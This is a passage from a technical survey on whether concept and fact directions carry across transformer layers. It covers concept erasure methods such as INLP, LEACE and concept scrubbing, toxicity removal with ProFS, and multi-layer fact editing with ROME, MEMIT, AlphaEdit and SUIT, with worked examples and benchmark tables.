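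Even so, these experiments are compatible with considerable drift. Directions in Oskin's small models turn by an average of 29° per layer, and a turn of that size leaves 87% of a direction's length along its old axis. A model could therefore tolerate a skipped layer even if a concept's directions ten layers apart had little in common. Good overall predictions also don't show that any particular concept was preserved.

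### One map for many concepts

If each concept needs its own map, using one gives an editor no advantage over estimating the concept's direction again at the new layer. Gangloff's maps also worked fairly well on concepts they weren't fitted on, but when the layers were four apart, ablating the predicted vector would still leave 41–61% of the actual vector's length.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether such a map preserves a vector's effect, though between different language models instead of between layers. They fitted a rotation to the Jacobian-lens directions of 6,000 words and used it to carry directions for 300 other words from one model to another. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions carried over by an unrestricted linear map. Separately trained models can therefore share enough structure for one rotation to work for many words. However, the directions came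 from the middle or near the end of each model, so the result doesn't show that a rotation could connect an early layer to a late one. The test also covered only single words, and Henry leaves open whether one rotation could align all of his more abstract concepts across models.

*J-CoT* (2026) converts an activation from one layer to another by approximating it as a weighted sum of word directions at the first layer, then applying the same weights to the second layer's directions for those words, rather than using a single matrix. Each word's direction can turn by a different amount, but any part of the activation that the word directions don't capture is lost. In a similar decomposition, Gurnee and colleagues found that the word directions accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept vector's squared length.

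That small part may be enough for some edits. When Gurnee and colleagues used it to substitute a different item for the one a model had chosen, the new item reached the top five predictions in 59% of trials. The remainder of the vector, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5%. The test measures which word the model names, so the remainder may still matter for other behaviour.

### How a flexible map can mislead

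A linear map for a 4,096-dimensional stream has nearly 17 million parameters, so it can map 200 linearly independent concept vectors exactly onto any 200 targets, including random ones. Fitting the map to ordinary tokens helps, but with too few tokens it can still fit unrelated vectors fairly well, for the same reason that CCA can. Researchers therefore have to test the map on tokens and concepts they didn't use to fit it.

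The test concepts also need to differ enough from the ones used to fit the map. Hollowell's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were nearly identical, so a map that had only memorised where "afraid" goes would also appear to predict "scared". Murphy and Brostow partly guard against this by excluding test words that share a stem with the fitting words.

A flexible map can exaggerate similarity even when tested on data it wasn't fitted to. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tests maps on artificial 64-dimensional data with a known correlation between two sets of vectors. The researchers fitted each map on 50,000 points and tested it on others. The rotation understated the correlation by only 0.004 on average, but the full linear map overstated it by 0.063. When the true value was 0.1, the linear map gave 0.151. With so many points for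 so few dimensions, memorisation can't explain much of the overstatement. The linear map may have given more weight to dimensions that happened to match well.

The shuffling controls for similarity scores also work for maps. For example, Murphy and Brostow include a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs of words. Another control applies the real map to the difference between two arbitrary groups of texts. If the map predicts that difference as well as it predicts fear or sentiment, it describes how the whole residual stream changes between layers, not anything specific to those concepts. An editor could still use the map to carry the concepts' directions from one layer to another.

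## Removing a concept from every layer

Removing a concept at one layer may not stop a model from using it, because later layers can add it back. To remove it everywhere, an editor can remove the same direction at every layer or fit a separate eraser to each. Which works better depends on how similar the layers' directions are and on what the eraser does at a single layer.

### Erasing a concept at one layer

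The simplest eraser is the orthogonal projection used for ablation. For a unit vector u, or a subspace with an orthonormal basis in the columns of U, it replaces each activation h with

h − u(uᵀh), or h − UUᵀh

This sets the component along u to zero for every text. Whether it also removes the concept depends on where u comes from.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, took their directions from linear classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier with weights W₁ to detect the concept. It then projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that W₁ maps to zero. (Some fact editors use a null space for the opposite purpose, to protect stored facts.) The first classifier is now useless, but a new one can often still find the concept, so INLP trains another on the projected activations and repeats. After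 n rounds the eraser is

P = P_N(Wₙ) ⋯ P_N(W₂) P_N(W₁)

where P_N(W) is the projection onto the null space of W. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors in which a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, a linear classifier managed 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

INLP needs many rounds because a good classifier's weights usually don't point along the difference in means. Suppose the two class means differ by m = (1, 1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The best linear classifier gives the noisier axis less weight, so its weights are (1, 0.25). Projecting out that direction leaves a mean difference of (−0.18, 0.71), about half as long as before, which the next classifier can use. Projecting out m itself leaves no difference in means.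 *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the nearest neighbours of other words less.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure, proves that giving every class the same mean is both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. It is sufficient because a linear classifier's average score over a class is its score for the class mean, so equal means give equal average scores. If the loss is convex, replacing every score with that average can't increase the loss, and the result is a constant guess.

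Many projections make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix, and W = Σ^(−1/2) the matrix that whitens the activations. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the whitened differences between class means. Then

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

(If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take its place.) For a concept that is either present or absent, this simplifies to

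r(x) = x − m · mᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

LEACE measures the concept along the best classifier's direction, Σ⁻¹m, and subtracts it along the difference in means, m. For a concept with k classes, it removes at most k − 1 directions.

Besides covering only linear classifiers, the guarantee applies only to convex losses, which include the usual training losses but not accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank two groups correctly when their means are equal. For example, one group might always score 0, while the other scores −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise. Both average zero, yet the first group outranks the second in 90% of pairs. The guarantee also holds only for the dataset as a whole. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, gender might be undetectable across all professions and still detectable among nurses.

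That second limit may explain the gender-bias result in *LEACE*. In the experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, using last-layer vectors from BERT, an older model that turns text into vectors but isn't built to write text. Before erasure, the rates at which the classifier recognised women's and men's professions differed by 0.198 (a root mean square over professions). Erasing gender cut this gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Because the experiment used only the final layer, it doesn't show how erasers work across layers.

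### Fitting the erasers in sequence

*LEACE* also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The method fits an eraser to the first layer's input and applies it. It then runs the layer on the changed activations, fits the next eraser to the layer's output, and repeats this through the last layer. Each erasure changes the activations that later erasers receive, so erasers fitted to the unmodified model might fail when applied together, as Henry's simultaneous ablations may have.

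The main test removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text. One control removed random subspaces of the same dimension. Another eraser, spectral attribute removal (SAL), also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations between coordinates.

| Model | Unmodified | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
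|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is the loss of a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone. Since LEACE and SAL remove the same linearly available information, the extra loss under SAL must come from collateral damage. LEACE seems to cause some too. Under LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than the frequency baseline, which doesn't use parts of speech either, so losing that information can't fully explain the result. Scrubbing every layer may produce activations that later layers can't process properly. The random control wouldn't detect this if random directions carry much less of the residual stream's variance than part-of-speech directions do.

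All the erasers in this comparison were fitted in sequence, so it doesn't show how much the sequential fitting helped.

A smaller experiment erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE had only mild effects before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions at each layer it edited, while LEACE removed 17. The layer where a model seems to rely on a concept can therefore depend on the erasure method.

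### The cost of one shared direction

Suppose an editor skips the separate fitting and projects one unit vector u out of every layer. Let m be the difference in means at some layer, and c its cosine with u. The projection removes a component of length c‖m‖, so by Pythagoras what remains has length

√(1 − c²) · ‖m‖

Projecting out one direction removes c² of another's squared length, where c is the cosine between them. At c = 0.285, Henry's average between the two ends of a segment, this removes 8% of the squared length and leaves 96% of the length. Halving the length requires a cosine of 0.87, and removing nine tenths of it requires 0.995. For two estimates of one direction at the same layer, with a cosine of 0.970, projecting out one would still leave 24% of the other's length.

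Reusing a LEACE eraser at another layer can be worse than reusing an orthogonal projection. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a difference in means, but LEACE can, because it measures along one direction and subtracts along another. If the eraser for m = (1, 1) in the example above is applied at a later layer where the difference is (1, −1), it turns that difference into (0.4, −1.6), which is 17% longer. Projecting out (1, 1) orthogonally would leave (1, −1) unchanged, since the two are perpendicular.

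These calculations treat the later difference as fixed, but erasing a concept early also changes what later layers compute. Suppose a component of length 1 persists from an early layer, and later layers add a perpendicular component of length 3.36, which gives the cosine of 0.285. If later layers compute half of that addition from the early component, erasing the early component leaves a difference of length 1.68, or 48% of the original 3.51. If they compute all of it from the early component, nothing remains. Removing u at every layer also removes anything that later layers write back along u.

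Henry's ablations suggest that real models are somewhere in between, since ablating shallow segments only partly reduced the separation at the deepest segment. Later layers may overcompensate, which would explain why ablation often increased the final separation in two GPT-2 models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a more favourable case, in which a direction taken from one layer works across the whole network.

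### Ablating sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) measured how ablating sentiment directions affected a model's answers. They estimated a direction at each layer by searching for the one along which swapping activations between positive and negative texts changed the output most. They then ablated these directions at every token and every layer while Pythia-2.8B classified sentences from film reviews.

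The test used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablation lowered it to 62%, where 50% is chance, and shrank the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both figures by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction therefore removed most of the model's ability to use sentiment. Removing a direction chosen for its effect on the output doesn't necessarily make the class means equal, so linear traces of sentiment may have survived.

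Ablating sentiment only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, about half of the total loss, because the model had stored the preceding phrase's sentiment there. An eraser applied only to emotional words would miss that stored sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues don't test whether a single direction would have been enough, but another of their experiments suggests it might have been. They took a sentiment direction from the first layer of GPT-2 Small and appear to have measured the activation along it in later layers. In 96% of 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the activation at the negated word reversed between layers 1 and 10.

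It was unclear whether later layers in Claude revise an emotion vector along its original direction or write the new version along another. In this small model, at least part of the revision seems to happen along the original direction, which would favour a shared direction. The test measures only that direction, so another could still carry some of the sentiment at layer 10.

### Editing toxicity out of the weights

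Ablation has to run every time the model does. An editor can instead change the weights once so that the layers no longer write along the concept's directions. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxicity with a method called ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), first named DeTox.

ProFS starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. At each layer it will edit, it stacks the toxic activations in a matrix X⁺ and the non-toxic ones in X⁻. It also computes the mean non-toxic activation μ, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation. It subtracts the two matrices and removes the direction of μ from the result:

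T = (X⁺ − X⁻)(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

The subtraction is meant to cancel the context that both texts in a pair share. A singular value decomposition of T gives its strongest directions v₁, v₂, …, and the first k of them span the toxic subspace. With P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ, ProFS then edits the second weight matrix of the layer's feed-forward network, the one that writes to the residual stream:

W_edited = (I − P)W

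The edited feed-forward network can't write along the toxic directions through this matrix. Toxic content from the input vectors, attention, or unedited layers stays in the residual stream, so ProFS removes less than ablation at the same layers would.

Removing the direction of μ was essential. Without that step, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense. The subtraction probably doesn't cancel all of the context, because the paired texts often share little beyond their opening words. At layer 14, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth corresponded to topics such as news and politics. Uppaal and colleagues therefore kept only two directions for GPT-2 Medium, though they kept ten for the larger models.

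With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered the toxicity of GPT-2 Medium's continuations from 48.0% to 26.8%, measured on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on the same kind of pairs, lowered it to 37.6%. With 50 pairs, ProFS reached 30.6% and DPO 47.4%. ProFS did more damage to this model's general ability. It raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO raised it to 29.8. In four models with 6–7 billion parameters, ProFS changed the average score on seven standard tasks by less than one point.

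ProFS also worked almost as well when the researchers swapped the labels in half of the pairs (28.2%), because reversing the sign of a row of T doesn't change T's singular directions. The same swap would nearly cancel out a difference in means. But the subspace doesn't distinguish "more toxic" from "less toxic", so the edit stops the layer from writing either.

#### Which layers to edit

Uppaal and colleagues also varied the range of edited layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24:

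| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing every layer was worse than editing only the last ten, although it included the same ten edits. Removing a concept from more layers therefore doesn't necessarily remove more of it from the output. The early edits must have done enough harm to cancel the benefit of the later ones, possibly because the strongest early-layer differences between the texts concern individual words, which the rest of the model needs for other purposes.

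(The main text gives layer 11 as the first edited layer, but the headline figure of 26.8% matches the run on layers 15–24.)

Editing layers 11 onward together changed the probabilities of selected words by about the sum of the changes from editing each layer alone. So within these later layers, removing toxicity from one layer seems to do little to prevent the layers after it from writing it.

A more recent paper, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), found something different when it trained toxicity out of Llama 3.1 8B by updating different groups of layers. Updating one or two layers had almost no effect, while updating three or more reduced toxicity much further on average, especially if they included middle and later layers. The size of the effect varied greatly between groups of the same size, which the paper takes as a sign that the layers interact.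 The two results may still be compatible, because small additive changes in word probabilities could leave the generated text as toxic as before until their total is large enough to change which words the model picks.

#### Do the toxic subspaces agree?

Uppaal and colleagues say that toxicity is "similarly encoded across layers". Their evidence is that the directions at layers 14 and 16 correspond to similar words. At both layers, the first two directions correspond to toxic words. The third corresponds to words about news and politics at layer 14, but to words about sex and violence at layer 16.

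Similar word lists are weak evidence of a small angle between two directions. Each list shows only the few highest-scoring tokens, and two directions can share these even when the angle between them is large. The layers are also only two apart, so the concept should look similar in both even if it drifts across the network.

The paper already contains a suitable measure. To check that the choice of texts doesn't matter, Uppaal and colleagues computed

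‖P_a P_b‖ / ‖P_b‖

for subspaces estimated from different samples at the same layer, and found very high agreement. For subspaces of equal dimension, this is the square root of the mean squared cosine. Computing it between layers would answer the question, and the same-layer values would serve as the noise floor. ProFS itself doesn't need the subspaces to agree, because it estimates a new one for every layer.

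### Whether the concept comes back

An erased concept can reappear at the same layer, at a later layer, or after further training.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied the first case in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Jiang trained a linear probe, ablated the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on the result. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the odd-or-even task, ablating the direction reduced the models' performance by less than 5%, which could suggest that the models didn't use the information.

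Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. In a four-layer transformer on the same task, this eliminated 94% of the above-chance accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by 0.1%. So the model did depend on the information, but the single ablation had not shown this.

This result is compatible with LEACE, which needs only one direction for a two-class concept, because Jiang removed the direction of the probe's weights rather than the difference in means. In Jiang's illustration, the stream holds two copies of a value y, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y), so a new probe can read the second copy. But the difference in means is (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0). INLP therefore removes many directions partly because of how it works, and the number it removes doesn't show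 that the concept occupies that many dimensions. Some of the 94% may also be collateral damage that removing random subspaces doesn't reproduce.

The next layer can rebuild a concept even after a perfect linear eraser has removed it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE at one point in a transformer trained on astronomical data. After a single attention step, a linear probe could read the erased quantity almost as well as in the unmodified model. The information must have survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, or in places the eraser didn't reach, and attention made it linearly readable again. This is a strong argument for fitting a new eraser after every layer, as concept scrubbing does. It also makes a probe's failure at the edited layer poor evidence that the rest of the model has lost the concept.

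Further training can bring back knowledge that a weight edit was meant to remove. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that existing erasure methods have this problem partly because they edit the feed-forward networks and ignore the words' input vectors. Editing those vectors as well lowered the accuracy regained through further training by up to 33% for existing methods, across 18 concepts. This fits Hollowell's finding that the input vectors alone reproduce much of the similarity structure among emotions. Removing a concept from every layer but not from the input vectors leaves a copy of it at the start of the model.

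### Side effects at different depths

The astronomy experiment also shows that an eraser can damage other concepts more lastingly than its target. The erased quantity returned almost immediately, but redshift, which the eraser wasn't meant to affect, became harder to read. At the end of the encoder, a probe explained 86.5% of the variation in redshift, compared with 91.8% in the unmodified model and 90.8% after a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels.

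Erasing the same concept can have different side effects at different layers, even when each layer has its own eraser. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted LEACE separately at each of BERT's 12 layers for three concepts, one of which was negation. Eight of eleven checks confirmed that the erasure affected mainly the tasks it should. One of the failed checks used the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on this task from 59% to 45.7%, as expected, but erasing it at deeper layers slightly improved performance on average. The paper's explanation is that erasure at those layers also removed misleading similarities between sentences. Someone who tested the erasure of negation at one layer could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about its effect at another.

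Removing separate directions at each layer can also be quite specific. Kocielnik and colleagues used each layer's own basis to remove groups of risk-taking directions, both from steering vectors and from the residual stream at every layer and token. One group of vectors changes a model's choices, and the other changes its questionnaire answers. Each kept 92–102% of its effect when the researchers removed the other group's directions. This was an easy case because the two groups were nearly perpendicular to begin with.

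None of these experiments compares one shared eraser with separate erasers on the same model and concept. That comparison would need three versions: a single direction erased at every layer, directions estimated at each layer of the unmodified model, and directions re-estimated after each earlier erasure. If the single direction worked as well as the re-estimated ones, despite low cosine similarity between the directions at different layers, later layers would have to be computing the concept mostly from the component of the activations that the single direction removes.

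## Editing facts in several layers at once

Fact editing is narrower than concept erasure. An editor might want a model to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" but otherwise behave as before. Several leading methods write each new fact into a few neighbouring layers, using a vector computed only at the last of them. This relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that the vector has much the same effect at all of those layers.

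### A weight matrix as a store of facts

The feed-forward network in each layer, also called an MLP, has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream into a longer vector k of neuron activations. The second, W, turns k into the vector m that the layer adds to the stream:

k = σ(W_in γ(h)), m = Wk

Here γ is the layer's normalisation and σ is a nonlinear function. Researchers call k a key and m a value. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the key encodes the subject and the value carries properties such as his sport. Attention in later layers moves this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "basketball".

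ROME (rank-one model editing), which dates from 2022, changes W in one layer so that the subject's key k* produces a new value v*. The output has to change by r = v* − Wk*. The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

since multiplying it by k* gives r. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, present ROME in this form. The update has rank one because everything it outputs is a multiple of r. For another key k, it adds r multiplied by k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*, so the edit spills over to subjects with similar keys. Suppose that Jordan's key is (2, 1, 0) and Kobe Bryant's is (2, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is active for every athlete. Bryant then receives 80% of Jordan's edit.

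The full version of ROME reduces the spillover. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over many ordinary keys. Among all matrices with Δk* = r, ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for those keys least, which means minimising tr(ΔCΔᵀ). Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = a k*ᵀ for some vector a, and the condition Δk* = r then determines a:

Δ = r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If C is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, Bryant receives 50% of the edit. The formula has the same structure as LEACE's eraser, which also measures along one direction and writes along another.

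### One target, several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Put the new facts' keys into the columns of K and the required output changes into the columns of R. MEMIT doesn't insist on an exact fit. It minimises ‖ΔK − R‖² + tr(ΔC₀Δᵀ), which gives

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator. If kᵀC₀⁻¹k is 4, for example, the edit adds only 80% of r to the layer's output for k.

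MEMIT edits a range of layers, such as 3–8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, in three steps:

1. At the last edited layer L, it uses gradient descent to find a vector δ that makes the model predict the new object when added to the stream h_L at the subject's last token. The target state is z = h_L + δ.
2. Starting with the earliest edited layer l, it updates W so that the layer adds a share of (z − h_L) / (L − l + 1).
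3. It runs the edited model again, records the new keys and the new h_L, and repeats step 2 at the next layer.

The denominator counts the layers still to be edited, including the current one. Meng and colleagues spread the change because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT runs the model again because an edit to one MLP changes the activations that every later MLP receives. These edits can be large. In GPT-J, δ can be up to three quarters as long as the stream's own vector.

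The standard test set is CounterFact, which uses false facts so that the model can't have learned them before the edit. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure on paraphrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the correct object remains more probable. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity for the unedited model. ROME, applied one fact at a time, scored about 50% on all three. Since each measure compares two objects, a model with no factual knowledge would also score roughly 50%.

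### What the spreading assumes

MEMIT finds the vector δ in layer L's coordinates but writes the first share of it several layers earlier, without transforming it. Meng and colleagues justify this by the additive structure of the residual stream, but what later layers add depends on what earlier layers have written. A share therefore reaches layer L intact only if the layers in between hardly respond to it.

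This condition differs from alignment in the sense of a concept having the same coordinates across layers. That alignment can fail even when a vector written at an early layer persists perfectly. MEMIT depends on how the layers respond to the written vector. An editor could use the layers' Jacobians to adjust each layer's share of the edit in advance, but MEMIT corrects errors afterwards by recomputing how much of the edit remains.

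Suppose that MEMIT edits layers 4–8 and that δ has length 10. With perfect transport, each layer writes a vector of length 2. Now suppose instead that every layer turns whatever arrives from below by 20° in one plane, so that the share from layer 4 is 80° off course by layer 8. If each layer wrote its original share of 2 regardless, the result would miss the target by 6.5. With recomputation, the edit proceeds as follows:

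| Layer | Distance to target before the edit | Length of the share written | Turn by layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 80° |
| 5 | 9.85 | 2.46 | 60° |
| 6 | 8.88 | 2.96 | 40° |
| 7 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 20° |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0° |

The first layer's share of the edit achieves almost nothing, but the later layers make up for it, and the last one closes the gap. MEMIT can therefore reach its target state even when its assumption that the layers share coordinates is false, so reaching the target is poor evidence for that assumption.

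The correction requires larger weight changes, because the shares in the example have a total length of 14.7 instead of 10. Attention may also have copied the misdirected early shares to other positions before layer 8 corrects the subject's token. Whatever the last layer fails to write remains uncorrected.

### Do the shares arrive?

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's share of δ separately in Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They added the share directly to the layer's MLP output and measured how much the new object's probability rose. The rise was close to 1 at the last edited layer, below 0.7 at every other layer, and below 0.1 at the first. When they instead optimised a separate vector for each layer, the rise was close to 1 at every layer.

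The decline could occur even if the shares didn't decay on the way. The first of five layers receives only a fifth of δ, which might have little effect, while the last receives all of it. Adding the whole of δ at every layer would be a fairer test of whether it decays.

Li and colleagues also compared the new values with a cosine, which fell with distance from the last layer. These values include the MLP's original output, so this measure has the same problem. Suppose the original output has length 1 and the best vector to add has length 5, is perpendicular to the output, and is identical at every layer. The cosine would still fall from 1 at the last layer to 0.83 at the first, because MEMIT adds only a fifth as much there.

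Another of their measurements avoids this problem. The distance between the full vectors optimised at layers l and L grew as the layers got further apart, so the best value for a fact seems to change with depth. But the experiments on steering for mathematical reasoning showed that many different vectors can produce the same output, so layer 8's vector might also work at layer 4, even if the optimum there is different.

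In the most informative experiment, the layers were edited in order, each with its own optimised vector. GPT-J needed an average of 10.5 optimisation steps at the first layer, 1.7 at the second and 0.1 at the third before it confidently predicted the new object. Llama-3-8B needed 25.0, 11.1 and 0.6. An edit computed for an early layer therefore survives well enough that the later layers need little further optimisation.

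Li and colleagues used this to design BLUE (boundary layer update), which edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a separate vector for each. It improved most scores, as the table in the next part shows. However, BLUE changes both the number of edited layers and how the vectors are chosen, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm came from reusing δ.

### Protecting other facts at each layer

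MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to leave the old ones untouched. They collect the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia at each edited layer and find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero. With these eigenvectors in the columns of Û, the projection is P = ÛÛᵀ. An update of the form ΔP then has almost no effect on the preserved keys:

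(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

AlphaEdit no longer needs a term for old knowledge, so it minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where V holds the new values and K_p the keys of earlier edits. With R = V − WK, the solution is

ΔP = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

The protection is only approximate. A set of 100,000 keys, each with thousands of coordinates, will normally span the whole space and leave no exact null space. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero.

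Each layer needs its own projection because a key's coordinates are the neurons of one particular MLP. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with the matching rows and columns of its weights, does not change what the model does, so the cosine between a subject's keys at layers 4 and 8 is meaningless. Values can be compared across layers because they are vectors in the residual stream. Checking whether subjects with similar keys at layer 4 also have similar keys at layer 8 would test relational alignment and indicate whether an edit spills over to the same subjects at both layers. There seems to be no published test of this.

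AlphaEdit still finds δ at the last layer and divides it up as MEMIT does. Fang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report these CounterFact scores after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, as efficacy / generalisation / specificity:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 |
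| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 |
| MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 / 94.1 / 83.8 | 99.7 / 96.9 / 74.6 |
| AlphaEdit with BLUE | 99.9 / 97.3 / 75.2 | 99.8 / 97.1 / 75.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with BLUE preserves neighbouring facts better than AlphaEdit, even though it lacks AlphaEdit's null-space projection. Much of MEMIT's damage to that model may therefore come from how it spreads an edit over layers.

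### Confining an edit to the entity and the object

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, restrict both the key and the value. Their method, SUIT, starts from the idea that a key mixes features of one entity with features common to many. They stack the keys of 10,000 subjects in a matrix, compute its singular value decomposition, and treat the strongest directions U as common. These are the directions that together hold a set share of the total squared length, 40% in one of their settings. The edit then uses only the rest of the key:

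k′ = k − UUᵀk

In the earlier example, removing the coordinate common to all athletes turns Jordan's key into (0, 1, 0). The simple rank-one update built from this key still applies the whole edit to Jordan, because k′ᵀk = k′ᵀk′, but applies none of it to Bryant.

For the value, SUIT looks for two unit vectors, w₁ to promote the new object and w₂ to suppress the old one. It changes the stream h at the last edited layer by

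δ′ = (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)w₁ + (hᵀw₁ − hᵀw₂)w₂

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and h has components of 1 and 5 along them, the change swaps these to 5 and 1. The formula simplifies to (hᵀw₂ − hᵀw₁)(w₁ − w₂), so each edit moves h along a single direction, w₁ − w₂. When w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the edit reverses h's component along that direction. SUIT therefore mainly limits how far an edit can move the stream, since the optimisation chooses a new direction for each fact.

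Park and colleagues used a stricter test than the one above, in which the right object must be the model's top prediction. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, the scores for generalisation / specificity were:

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 / 28.2 | 88.7 / 31.0 | 90.3 / 74.2 |
| GPT-J | 90.4 / 35.8 | 95.0 / 49.0 | 93.3 / 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0 / 9.2 | 91.6 / 43.4 | 86.8 / 74.4 |

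On zsRE, a question-answering test, SUIT had the best overall score in Llama-3-8B, but AlphaEdit was slightly ahead in the other two models.

Most of the gain in specificity comes from restricting the keys. In Llama-3-8B, restricting only the key gave 74.7% specificity and 77.9% generalisation, while restricting only the value gave 44.6% and 83.8%. Restricting both raised generalisation to 90.3%.

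The common directions contain some information about individual entities. On CounterFact subjects, they held 28% of the variance between keys. Park and colleagues take the larger share outside these directions as support for the split, but they compare total variance without adjusting for the number of dimensions, and the common subspace may have far fewer.

They also measured AlphaEdit at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, where the common directions accounted for 46% of the squared length of its change on the edited prompts and 81% on prompts about neighbouring subjects. Both figures should have been close to zero if AlphaEdit's projection protected the main directions of ordinary keys. Either the eigenvalue cut-off is too generous, or the Wikipedia keys don't represent these subjects well.

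### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose MEMIT's layers by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's input vectors, restores the original activations at one place in the model, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that the restored activations carry the fact.

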